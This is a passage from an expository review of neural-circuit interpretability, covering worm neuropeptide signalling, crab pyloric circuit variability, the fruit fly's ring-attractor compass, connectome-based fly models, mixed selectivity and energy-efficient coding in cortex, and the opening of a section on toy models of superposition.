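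Part of the remaining gap comes from signals that don't use synapses. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. A mutation called *unc-31* disrupts this release, and signalling in mutant worms matched the wiring somewhat better. The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has few outgoing synapses, all weak. Stimulating RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses were weak or absent. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells depend on single synaptic contacts that appear in only one of four worm connectomes. A search for similar cases found 53 pairs of neurons that showed a response in ordinary worms but not in mutants.

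The engineered worms were not quite normal. Before the team immobilised them, they crawled at about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Some of the simulation's assumptions may also be wrong. The RID result depends less on those assumptions, because the diagram itself shows that the wired routes are weak. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that drifting peptides may matter less for fast signalling in larger brains, where the distances are greater.

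The measured responses predicted which neurons are active together in an unstimulated worm better than the connectome did. Simulations based on wiring still lack the information in those responses. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* grouped neurons by how they synchronised in such a simulation. These groups differed meaningfully from those other researchers had derived from the atlas.

### One rhythm from many circuits

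A connectome also leaves out the electrical properties of the neurons. Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University has studied how much these properties matter in the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach in crabs and lobsters. One circuit in the ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, in which PD, LP and PY neurons fire bursts of spikes in that order.

A neuron called AB and the two PD neurons electrically connected to it form a pacemaker, which drives the rhythm by bursting without outside input. The pacemaker inhibits LP and PY, and when the inhibition wears off, they rebound and fire. LP fires first because the pacemaker inhibits it mainly through a fast synapse, while it inhibits PY mainly through a slow one. PY then inhibits LP, and the next pacemaker burst silences both.

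Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, used computer simulations to test how precisely an animal must set its synapses and cells for this to work. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from zero to a level that almost completely controls the receiving cell, which gave 135,000 combinations. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with a different mix of ion channels (the pores that carry current through a cell's membrane). This gave 150 combinations of cells, for a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

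They found that 4,047,375 of these circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. They then kept only the circuits in which 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, fell within the range recorded from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the original set. All 150 combinations of cells appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses still covered the full range of strengths. Even circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% on every feature could have very different settings.

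The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance) in only 0.1% of the successful circuits. This synapse is also weak in real animals.

Different settings can give the same rhythm because the rhythm depends on how the settings relate to each other. For example, LP has to recover before PY, and many pairs of recovery times meet that condition. A change that delays LP does no harm if another change also delays PY. There are also far more settings than features of the rhythm. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that many circuits must therefore map onto each pattern of activity.

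*Optimization and variability can coexist* studied a similar three-cell model in which 20 numbers set the quantities of the different channels. It calculated how quickly the rhythm departs from its target as those numbers change together in various combinations. The sensitivities were spread almost evenly over a logarithmic scale, so the rhythm is very sensitive to some combinations and barely affected by others. An animal's settings can therefore change a lot along the insensitive combinations with little effect on the rhythm. Feedback from a cell's electrical activity also adjusts its number of channels, which may be how different animals arrive at different working settings.

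A simulation can only show that circuits could vary this much. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to critically examine the conclusion that real circuits do. The best evidence comes from measuring several properties in the same animal. Goaillard et al. (2009) recorded the rhythm in 69 crabs. The slowest rhythm took nearly three times as long per cycle as the fastest, but each neuron started and stopped firing at nearly the same fraction of the cycle in every crab. In 22 preparations, they also measured the strength of the two synaptic inputs from the pacemaker to LP. The standard deviation was 33% of the mean for the input from AB and 41% for the input from PD.

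So real circuits do vary, though over a narrower range than the simulation allowed. The variation has some effect on the rhythm, since LP began to fire later in the cycle in crabs with stronger PD input (a correlation of 0.77). Goaillard et al. could see this only because they measured the synapse and the rhythm in the same crabs.

### The average of many animals

Researchers usually measure one property in some animals and another in others, then build a model from the averages. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (2002), Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues showed how this can go wrong. They made 2,000 model neurons, choosing the maximum strengths of five electrical currents at random. Of these, 164 fired in bursts of exactly one spike. They treated the 164 as the same neuron recorded in 164 animals, and built a new model neuron from their average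 values.

| Model neuron | Sodium conductance | Potassium conductance | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

The conductances are in millisiemens per square centimetre, and the potassium column gives only one of the neuron's potassium currents. The neuron needs enough sodium current to start a second spike in a burst and enough of this potassium current to recover from the first. A one-spike neuron is therefore low in at least one of the two. On a graph of sodium against potassium, the 164 neurons form an L, and their average falls in the empty space between its arms. Of 500 further neurons whose values lay within one standard deviation of the average, only 28% fired single spikes.

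Averaging over animals can thus describe a cell, or a circuit, that no animal has. Averaging sometimes works, and an average of the neurons that fired two spikes per burst also fired two. But researchers can't tell whether it will work by measuring each current separately. In real crabs, Golowasch and colleagues found that three potassium conductances in one identified neuron varied three- to fourfold between animals.

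The crab circuit therefore has a good explanation at Marr's algorithmic level. The account of a pacemaker, inhibition and two rebounds applies to every healthy animal, unlike a list of conductances, which applies only to the animal it came from.

Settings that don't affect the normal rhythm may still matter under stress. Marder (2018), in an abstract for the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, reported that crabs cope well with large changes in temperature and acidity. More extreme changes make the rhythm break down, and they reveal differences between animals that had looked alike.

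A perfect map of synapses would also leave out the cells' conductances, and Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) found that the rhythms of model circuits are more sensitive to these than to the strengths of the synapses. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, they made 100 model circuits with similar rhythms, then randomly changed either the synapse strengths or the cells' conductances by up to a given percentage. Changing the cells' conductances disrupted the rhythm more in all 100 circuits. Some of the difference may arise because they varied 27 cell conductances but only seven synapses.

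### The fly's compass

The fruit fly's heading circuit is probably the strongest evidence that an evolved circuit can be easy to understand. Theorists outlined how it works about two decades before anyone saw it, while trying to explain head-direction cells in mammals. Each of these cells fires when the animal faces a particular direction, and the cells keep tracking direction in the dark. In the mid-1990s, William Skaggs and colleagues, and separately Kechen Zhang, proposed a kind of network now called a ring attractor.

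In a ring attractor, each neuron stands for one heading, and neighbouring neurons on the ring stand for neighbouring headings. Each neuron excites those close to it, directly or through other cells, and inhibits neurons all around the ring. If a landmark activates a few neurons at one point, they excite each other and stay active after the landmark disappears. The wider inhibition silences the rest of the ring, leaving a single bump of activity. Because the connections follow the same pattern all the way round, the bump is equally stable at any position, and its position serves as a memory of the heading.

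The bump also has to move when the animal turns. For this, theorists added two further sets of neurons. Both receive a copy of the bump, but one set sends it back displaced slightly clockwise and the other slightly anticlockwise. For a simplified calculation, suppose that the bump is a cosine centred on ψ, that the displacement is δ, and that the two sets send back signals of strength a and b. The neuron for heading θ then receives

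a cos(θ − ψ − δ) + b cos(θ − ψ + δ)

This sum is largest at θ = ψ + s, where

tan s = ((a − b) / (a + b)) × tan δ

When the animal goes straight, a equals b, so s is zero and the bump stays where it is. A turn makes one set more active. If the displacement is 45 degrees and a is three times b, the new peak lies about 27 degrees further round. The copies then move with the bump, so it keeps shifting until the turn ends. The circuit thus adds up turning speed over time to keep track of direction.

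Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found such a bump in 2015, when they imaged the brains of tethered flies walking in virtual surroundings. It appears in E-PG neurons, whose branches are arranged around a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body. The bump is about 82 degrees wide when the fly sees a single bright bar. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, it follows the fly's turns even in darkness and persists when the fly stops moving. *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* describes how the bump rotates in the opposite direction to the body, as a compass needle seems to when someone turns the case.

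Neurons that track heading could be copying a heading computed elsewhere, so tracking alone would not prove that the circuit is a ring attractor. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate E-PG neurons at a place on the ring away from the existing bump. A new bump formed there and the old one vanished, as the theory predicts if inhibition allows only one bump. The circuit then maintained the artificial bump and moved it much as it would a natural one.

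*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* identified a second population of neurons, the P-EN neurons, that carries turning signals and pushes the bump around the ring. *A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance* describes how they link each E-PG neuron to its neighbours on either side. Delta7 neurons supply the inhibition. Connectome studies have since confirmed that the E-PG network has the structure of a ring attractor.

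The main reservation concerns how smoothly the bump moves. *In silico Interrogation of Insect Central Complex* points out that it sometimes jumps, and suggests that the ellipsoid body may have a limited number of separate stable states. But the bump can also jump in a ring attractor, if strong input arrives at a distant point and inhibition then suppresses the old bump. Another concern is that a ring with so few neurons might move the bump only between fixed positions. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* argues that a handful of neurons is enough for an accurate, continuous representation.

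"The position of the bump is the fly's heading" is a short statement that correctly predicted new behaviour, so the circuit is interpretable in the sense used here. It helped that researchers had a theory before they looked, which Jonas and Kording lacked when their methods missed the adder. It also helped that the fly's neurons are arranged in a physical ring, so the bump is visible under a microscope. Mammals' head-direction cells are scattered across several brain regions, as *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* notes, and nobody has been able to measure the connections between them. The joint activity of these cells also traces out a ring, so mammals may use the same algorithm in a form that is much harder to see. The fly's layout keeps the connections between neurons for neighbouring headings short. Saving wiring may therefore have made this circuit easier to understand, as it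 did in Clune and colleagues' simulations, but that is a guess.

### Models built from the fly's wiring

Most circuits in the fly brain have no such theory. Some researchers instead copy the connections from the connectome into a model and fill in what is missing. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for the part of the brain that detects visual motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 adjustable numbers, because neurons of the same type share the same properties. The researchers set these numbers by training the model to estimate motion in film clips, without using any recordings of neurons.

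They trained 50 such models and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. For all 32 cell types with a known answer, the ten models' typical prediction was correct about whether the cell responds more to brightening or to dimming. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect motion in particular directions.

The trained models detect motion much as real flies do. The type of T4 neuron that responds to upward motion receives fast excitation from one point in the visual field and slower inhibition from a point above it. When a bright edge moves up, the excitation arrives first and the neuron responds. When the edge moves down, it reaches the upper point first, so the delayed inhibition arrives with the excitation and cancels much of it.

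Accurate predictions required both the wiring and training on the task. Models with the right wiring but random parameters could predict responses to brightening and dimming, but predicted responses to the direction of motion poorly. Models trained on the task also predicted activity poorly when they were built using only the connections between cell types, not those between individual cells.

The wiring and the task together did not always determine how a neuron would respond. The 50 models split into three groups over the T4 neuron for upward motion. It preferred upward motion in the first group, downward motion in the second, and neither in the third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the first group, which was correct, did best by a small margin. Two of the neuron's inputs, Mi4 and Mi9, swapped their preferences for brightening and dimming between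 the first two groups. Recording from the T4 neuron alone would therefore show which group is right and which change in brightness each input prefers.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when a connectome is likely to be enough to predict activity. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each network's activity from its wiring and its task. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the correlation between real and reconstructed activity was 0.85. When 80% existed, it fell to 0.38, because many more connection strengths were unknown. Adding rough measurements of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

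In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled the fly's whole central brain, about 127,400 neurons, without any training. Every neuron follows the same rule, in which incoming spikes raise or lower its voltage in proportion to the number of synapses, the voltage leaks back towards rest, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. The researchers were free to choose only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

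| | Motion model | Whole-brain model |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the connectome | Connections and synapse counts | Connections and synapse counts |
| Excitation or inhibition | Inferred from transmitters and receptors | Inferred from transmitters |
| Adjustable numbers | 734, set by training | 1, chosen by the researchers |
| Simplifying assumption | Cells of one type are identical | All cells follow one rule and are silent at rest |
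| Left out | Electrical synapses, neuromodulators | Electrical synapses, neuropeptides, cell shape, internal state |

To test the model, Shiu and colleagues simulated activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons. This activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When they shuffled the connection strengths, only one simulation in 100 still activated that motor neuron. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and ten did. Four of the other 95 types also did, contrary to the model's prediction.

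Across 164 predictions, the model was right 91% of the time. This somewhat overstates its success, because most neurons don't move the proboscis. In one experiment on 106 neuron types, predicting "no effect" for every type would have been right for 92 of them. Excluding that experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%. Some of its correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons, Ir94e, attracted flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, except when the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both predictions.

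In another case, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, and imaging confirmed this, although a person looking at the wiring would naturally expect both groups to activate it. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, but nobody has yet tested this explanation in flies.

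The failures mostly involved things the model leaves out. Its neurons are silent at rest, so inhibiting them has no effect, and the model can't represent a neuron that works by silencing another inhibitory neuron. This may be why it missed the cell type Phantom. It also failed to predict the role of another cell type, Usnea, in feeding. Blocking a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea had the same effect as silencing the neuron, which suggests that Usnea signals partly with peptides, like RID in the worm.

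Some predictions from the wiring have not yet been tested experimentally. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the diagram of the fly's visual system to propose that six little-studied cell types detect the orientation of edges. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* analysed the wiring of the whole brain and concluded that its activity is best described by small, largely independent groups of neurons, so that stimulating one group has little effect on the others. If so, much of the fly brain might be understandable piece by piece. Other analyses of similar data found short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread widely. Researchers will have to stimulate neurons across the fly brain, as Randi and colleagues did in the worm, to find out how far signals spread.

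## Prefrontal cells that respond to combinations

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports memory and decisions, are often much harder to describe than those in the fly's compass, which each stand for a heading. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) describes a cell in a monkey that had learned two memory tasks. The cell fired mainly for two particular objects, but only when they came second in a sequence, after a certain other object, and only during one of the tasks.

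A cell has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of task variables. It mixes an object and a task linearly if it adds five spikes per second for the object and three for the task, whatever else is happening. If it responds to the object only during that task, the mixing is nonlinear, because its activity isn't the sum of a response to the object and a response to the task. Unlike superposition, which comes from having too few units, mixed selectivity can arise even when there are plenty of cells.

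### Why combinations might be useful

Suppose an animal sees a square or a diamond that is either blue or green, which makes four conditions. A cell further along with a yes-or-no output, such as whether to expect a reward, sorts these conditions into two groups. Each condition can go into either group, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort them, including the two that put all four in the same group.

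We assume this cell is a linear readout, meaning it fires if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. This is about the simplest description of what a neuron does.

| Condition | Colour cell | Shape cell | Conjunction cell | Colour + shape − 2 × conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

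With only the colour and shape cells as inputs, a readout can make 14 of the 16 splits. For example, it can output yes for both blue shapes, or for only the blue square. But it can't output yes for only the green square and the blue diamond (the XOR of blue and square), or for only the blue square and the green diamond.

To see why, call the threshold t. The readout must stay silent for the green diamond, whose total is zero, so t is at least zero. It must fire for the green square and the blue diamond, so each of the two weights is greater than t. The total for the blue square is the sum of both weights, which is also greater than t because t is at least zero. The readout therefore fires for the blue square, when it should be silent. A similar argument rules out the opposite split.

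Adding one cell that fires only for the blue square makes all 16 splits possible. Weights of 1, 1 and −2 give the totals in the last column, and a threshold of 0.5 then produces the XOR. Reversing the signs of the weights and threshold produces the opposite answer. The added cell has to mix colour and shape nonlinearly, because a cell that only summed them would add nothing the readout can't already compute.

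On a graph with one axis per cell, the colour and shape cells place the four conditions at the corners of a square. No straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The conjunction cell adds a third axis that lifts one corner above the other three, and a plane can then separate any group of corners from the rest. Neuroscientists say the cell has raised the *dimensionality* of the representation, the number of axes needed to locate all the points.

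Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) review this argument and the evidence for it. A linear readout can generate a huge number of different responses from high-dimensional activity, but many of them are impossible when the cells are highly specialised. An animal could learn a new rule by changing the weights into its readout cells and leaving the prefrontal cells as they are.

The nonlinear combinations that the argument calls for could be simple. Four cells that each fired for a different condition would also allow all 16 splits, and a person could describe each cell in a few words. Rigotti and colleagues found that their own recordings did not fit this scheme. The cells typically responded in many conditions, and the most selective ones contributed little to the dimensionality.

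These mixed responses may come from random wiring. In several models, randomly connected neurons produce a wide variety of nonlinear mixtures of their inputs, so a brain could get a flexible code without specifying which cell connects to which. Anne Churchland, a neurobiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, says in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that a less structured brain is easier to organise because its nerve fibres don't need precise targets.

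### Monkeys remembering two objects

Rigotti and colleagues tested the flexibility argument on recordings of 237 cells from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one object from a set of four and, after a short delay, a different object from the same set. After another delay, the monkey did one of two tasks. In recognition blocks, it saw a new sequence and had to release a bar if the sequence matched the one in memory. In recall blocks, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it remembered, in the order they had appeared. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks make 24 conditions.

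There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to split 24 conditions into two groups. Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of these splits a linear readout of the prefrontal activity could make. They trained readouts on some trials and tested them on others, so that a readout that had merely memorised noise would fail. They then converted the number of workable splits, N, into a dimensionality:

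d = log₂ N

If every split works, the dimensionality d is 24. As Rigotti and colleagues included more cells, their estimate of d levelled off near this maximum. Simulated cells that each coded a single variable, with as much noise as the real cells, gave a d below 8, which means that fewer than 256 splits worked.

For populations larger than 237 cells, the researchers added artificial cells. They made these by taking a real cell's responses and swapping the object labels, so that a response to object A became a response to object B. They verified that this procedure didn't create extra dimensions, but they assumed that unrecorded prefrontal cells have the same kinds of preferences as the recorded ones, only for different objects.

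The dimensionality of the cells' activity was related to whether the monkeys performed the task correctly. Only the recall task had enough errors to analyse, which left 12 conditions and 121 cells. Dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Differences in the number of trials, the average firing rate or the variability of single cells did not explain the drop. The difference between correct and error trials disappeared when the researchers subtracted the nonlinear part of each cell's response, but remained when they subtracted the linear part instead.

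These results suggest that the nonlinear combinations help the monkey choose correctly, but they don't prove it. A lapse of attention, for example, might both disturb the combinations and cause the error. Rigotti and colleagues argue that strongly nonlinear cells are especially sensitive to influences unrelated to the task, so the most useful kind of mixing would also be the most easily disrupted.

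### What population decoding can and cannot show

Population decoding uses a probe to read a variable from the activity of many cells. Rigotti and colleagues combined cells recorded in different sessions into one artificial population. This discards any fluctuations that cells share from moment to moment, but the loss seemed to have little effect on decoding accuracy.

Decoding can recover information that no single cell appears to carry. For example, a cell might fire for object C in the recognition task and for object D in the recall task. If both objects are equally common, its average firing is the same in the two tasks, so a standard test would not detect any selectivity for the task. But if another cell's firing indicates which object the monkey saw, a decoder can identify the task from the two cells together.

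Rigotti and colleagues tested whether real cells carry information in this way. They added noise that made each cell's average response the same in both tasks but preserved the differences between individual conditions. Early in the trial, they could no longer decode the task. But as the monkey saw more objects and the number of conditions grew, decoding accuracy rose well above chance.

The choice of probe affects the conclusion. A sufficiently powerful probe could calculate the XOR of colour and shape from the two separate cells in the table, so its success would reflect its own calculation, not something already present in the cells' activity. Researchers therefore often limit the probe to a weighted sum and a threshold, to show which distinctions a simple neuron further along could pick up directly.

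Brain activity can contain information that an animal doesn't use. When the monkeys answered wrongly, a decoder could still identify both remembered objects as accurately as when they answered correctly. To find out whether the nonlinear combinations guide behaviour, researchers would have to alter them and see whether the monkeys' choices change, much as Kim and colleagues did in flies when they moved the bump in the compass.

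### The energy cost of mixing

Spikes use energy, so a neural code is under pressure to be efficient as well as flexible. In the earlier two-unit example with dogs and fields, the tilted and aligned codes used the same energy, measured as the sum of the squared activities. But that example allowed activity to fall below zero. A neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes, and Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) show in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that, under this limit, separate cells can use less energy.

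Suppose that two variables, x and y, each range from −1 to 1 and average zero. A cell that codes x needs an offset of at least 1 to keep its firing from going negative, so it fires at x + 1. For any cell whose signal averages zero,

average squared firing = variance of the signal + offset²

Two mixed cells that carry (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 hold the same code as two separate cells that carry x and y, rotated by 45 degrees. Rotation doesn't change the total variance, so any difference in energy use between the two versions comes from the offsets.

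If x and y vary independently over their whole ranges, both are sometimes close to −1, so the cell carrying (x + y)/√2 needs an offset of √2. The cell carrying (x − y)/√2 needs the same offset because x is sometimes near −1 when y is near 1. The squared offsets total 4 for the mixed cells and 2 for the separate ones.

Suppose instead that x and y are never extreme together, so that |x| + |y| is at most 1 and the possible pairs fill a diamond. Each variable can still reach −1, so separate cells still need squared offsets totalling 2. But neither mixture falls below −1/√2, so the mixed cells need squared offsets totalling only 1.

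| Possible pairs | Code | Offset of each cell | Total of squared offsets | Average energy, if all pairs are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Separate | 1 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Square | Mixed at 45° | 1.41 | 4 | 4.67 |
| Diamond | Separate | 1 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Diamond | Mixed at 45° | 0.71 | 1 | 1.33 |

Whittington and colleagues prove a general version of the result for the square. They assume independent variables with the same variance and range, and cells whose responses are linear and never negative. They hold the total variance fixed, since otherwise the population could save energy by not responding at all. Under these conditions, each cell in the code that uses the least energy responds to at most one variable. They prove a similar result for networks that receive only mixtures of the variables. The published version of this second theorem omitted some necessary assumptions,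 which a later version adds.

They also trained artificial networks on inputs that mixed six independent variables. When activity had to be non-negative and both activity and weights were penalized, the networks developed a separate group of units for each variable. Removing any one of these constraints led to units that responded to a mix of variables. When the inputs were nonlinear functions of the variables, only the later layers separated the variables, probably because the early layers had to undo the nonlinearity first.

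When variables range independently, the code that uses the least energy can also be readable cell by cell. Whittington and colleagues use this to explain why rodents have separate grid cells and object-vector cells. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced places as the animal moves, while object-vector cells fire when it is at a particular distance and direction from an object. If objects turn up in different places on different occasions, the animal's position in the room and its position relative to an object vary independently, which favours separate cells. If the objects never moved, the theory would predict more mixing.

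### Which combinations occur

In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to variables that are not independent. They find that modularity depends most on which extreme combinations of the variables ever occur.

Two features that are each either −1 or 1 and agree nine times out of ten are strongly correlated. But all four combinations occur, so mixed cells need their full offsets and separate cells still use less energy. In the diamond, x and y are uncorrelated if all pairs are equally likely, yet mixed cells use less energy because the corners are missing. The exact condition that Dorrell and colleagues derive does depend on correlations, but if every extreme combination occurs, separate cells always use the least energy.

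The researchers built a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best code from separate to mixed. They also trained a nonlinear network on images with one lit pixel to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When the two answers varied independently, each unit specialised in one of them. The units became increasingly mixed as the researchers removed combinations at the corners of the range, but not when they removed combinations along the diagonal.

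The switch between the two codes is probably less abrupt in brains. The theory requires the cells to carry both variables without error, so even one very rare combination can change which code it predicts. A real cell could fall silent for that combination, causing only a small error.

Dorrell and colleagues use the idea to explain why the firing patterns of grid cells shift towards rewarded places in some experiments but not in others. They argue that the experiments differ in whether place and reward vary independently. They also suggest that saving energy could explain some of the mixed selectivity that neuroscientists usually attribute to flexibility.

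The 45-degree mixtures in the diamond are linear, so they save energy but don't let a readout make any new splits. A mixed cell therefore supports the flexibility argument only if it mixes nonlinearly, as many cells did in the monkeys' memory task.

Whether a cell looks mixed also depends on the variables the researcher chooses. If one cell responds to x + y and another to x − y, both look mixed when the data are described in terms of x and y. A researcher who rotated the axes by 45 degrees, using x + y and x − y as the variables, would find that each cell carries exactly one variable and would call it easy to interpret.

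### Specialists and generalists in the mouse cortex

In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for specialised cells across the mouse cortex. They used recordings of 43 regions from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that had many mice perform the same task. An image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre and earn water. In some blocks of trials, 80% of the images appeared on the left, and in others 80% appeared on the right.

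Posani and colleagues analyzed 13,733 cells in the first version of their study and more than 14,000 in a later one. For each cell, they measured how strongly its firing depended on eight variables: the side and contrast of the image, the type of block, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. If a region contained distinct types of specialized cells, its cells should fall into groups whose members have similar profiles. A computer can find groups in almost any data, so the researchers compared each region with random data with the same mean and covariance but no real groups.

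Only the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and one part of the primary touch area had significantly clearer groups than the random data. The groups became less clear from sensory regions towards those more involved in cognition, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between clarity and a region's position in that order. When the researchers pooled cells from the whole cortex, they found clear groups again, because different regions favour different variables.

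The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Stefano Fusi, one of its senior authors, says in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, that specialised neurons exist but "are the exceptions". However, the result applies to one task, and the eight variables predicted only about 16% of the variation in a cell's firing on average. A cell that looks like a generalist here might specialise in something that didn't vary in the task.

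Other recordings suggest that prefrontal responses are more structured. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* compared the responses of medial prefrontal and parietal cells across four types of trial and four periods within each trial. In both areas, the response profiles differed significantly from a random mixture. A 2019 study of rats, mentioned in The Transmitter, also found prefrontal neurons tuned to confidence and reward.

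To measure flexibility, Posani and colleagues reduced four of the variables to two values each, which gave 16 conditions. In each region, they merged any conditions that a decoder couldn't tell apart, which left 5 to 16 conditions per region. They then divided these conditions into two groups in 200 random ways and tested whether a linear readout could tell the groups apart. In almost every region, it could for about 90% or more of the divisions.

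This is weaker support for the flexibility argument than it may seem. Merging the conditions removed any distinctions that a region did not represent, and a division counted as a success if the readout was at least 65% accurate, when guessing gives 50%. The three regions with groups of specialists also scored close to the maximum, so some specialisation doesn't seem to prevent flexible readout. Posani and colleagues also point out that networks with random connections usually have high dimensionality before they learn anything. The scores could therefore mean that brains benefit from mixed cells, or just that random wiring produces them.

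Another measure of dimensionality, which depends on how evenly the activity spreads over different directions, did rise from sensory to cognitive areas, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Neuroscience has no single definition of dimensionality, as an essay in The Transmitter explains, so researchers can correctly describe the same activity as both high- and low-dimensional.

### How learning changes the mixture

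The flexibility and energy arguments may apply at different times. An animal that doesn't yet know which features matter would benefit from a code that keeps every distinction available. Once it knows the rule, it could save energy by representing only what the rule requires. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues tested this idea in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) by recording from two macaques as they learned a rule from scratch.

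On each trial, a monkey saw a blue or green circle and then a square or a diamond. Only blue followed by a square and green followed by a diamond led to a reward. Separating these two pairs from the other two is one of the two splits that a linear readout can't make from separate colour and shape cells. The shape was also either wide or narrow, which did not affect the reward. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze still, but as they learned, they more often looked away early when a trial would bring no reward.

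Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 prefrontal cells during training, starting with the monkeys' first session, and divided the sessions into four stages. They compared the cells with two model populations. In the random model, each cell responds to colour, shape and their XOR with independent random strengths. In the minimal model, cells respond only to the XOR, which is all a monkey needs to predict the reward. The researchers derived the minimal model mathematically by finding the responses that best support the prediction while keeping total firing low. Their derivation, like that of Whittington and colleagues, is based on limiting energy use.

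In the first stage, the cells' responses were consistent with the random model. By the last stage, they had moved significantly towards the minimal one. Decoding of colour, shape and width became less accurate, while decoding of the XOR stayed about as accurate as before. Two colours, two shapes and two widths give eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. The average decoding accuracy over all 35 divisions fell significantly with learning.

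The monkeys then learned the same rule with a new pair of colours, pink and khaki, while the team recorded another 356 cells. At the start, a cell's preference between blue and green did not predict its preference between pink and khaki (a correlation of −0.15, not significantly different from zero). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained to distinguish one pair of colours could also distinguish the other. The team measured these responses before the monkeys had seen the shape, so a signal that a reward was coming can't explain the result.

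A purely random code lacks this kind of transfer. In the random model, a decoder trained to recognise a variable under some conditions performed at chance under others. The minimal model transferred the XOR perfectly, needed fewer cells for a reliable readout, and was less sensitive to noise. But a readout could not recover the colour or the shape from it if the rule changed.

The results seem to conflict with those of Rigotti and colleagues, who found that neural activity in trained monkeys had nearly the highest dimensionality possible, but the tasks differed. Rigotti's monkeys had to remember two objects in order, for either of two tests, which requires keeping many conditions distinct. The rule about colour and shape requires only one yes-or-no distinction. Wójcik and colleagues also point to differences in training, since many earlier studies taught a task in parts or switched between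 tasks in blocks. They suggest that the prefrontal cortex may keep a high-dimensional code when an animal has to switch between several conflicting tasks.

The learning study has limits. It involved only two monkeys, though a reanalysis of recordings from four others, made before and after they learned a matching task, found a similar shift. The team also moved its electrodes before every session to find new cells, so the study shows changes in the population, not in individual cells. Wójcik and colleagues also trained artificial networks with a penalty on firing, and these ended up with minimal responses. Because the networks received the XOR as one of their inputs, they can show why a brain might drop the other variables after learning, but not how it calculates the XOR.

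A cell like those in the minimal model has mixed selectivity for colour and shape, but its behaviour is simple to describe, because it responds according to whether the combination of colour and shape predicts a reward. A researcher who compared its average firing on blue and green trials, and then on square and diamond trials, would find no difference in either comparison and might conclude that the cell had nothing to do with the task.

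## Packing many features into few units, and unpacking them

Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, is hard to study in real networks because nobody has a list of the features they store. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training very small networks on features they had made up.

### Two features in one unit

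In the smallest case, a network must pass two features, x₁ and x₂, through one unit and then recover both. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. An active feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and an inactive one is zero.

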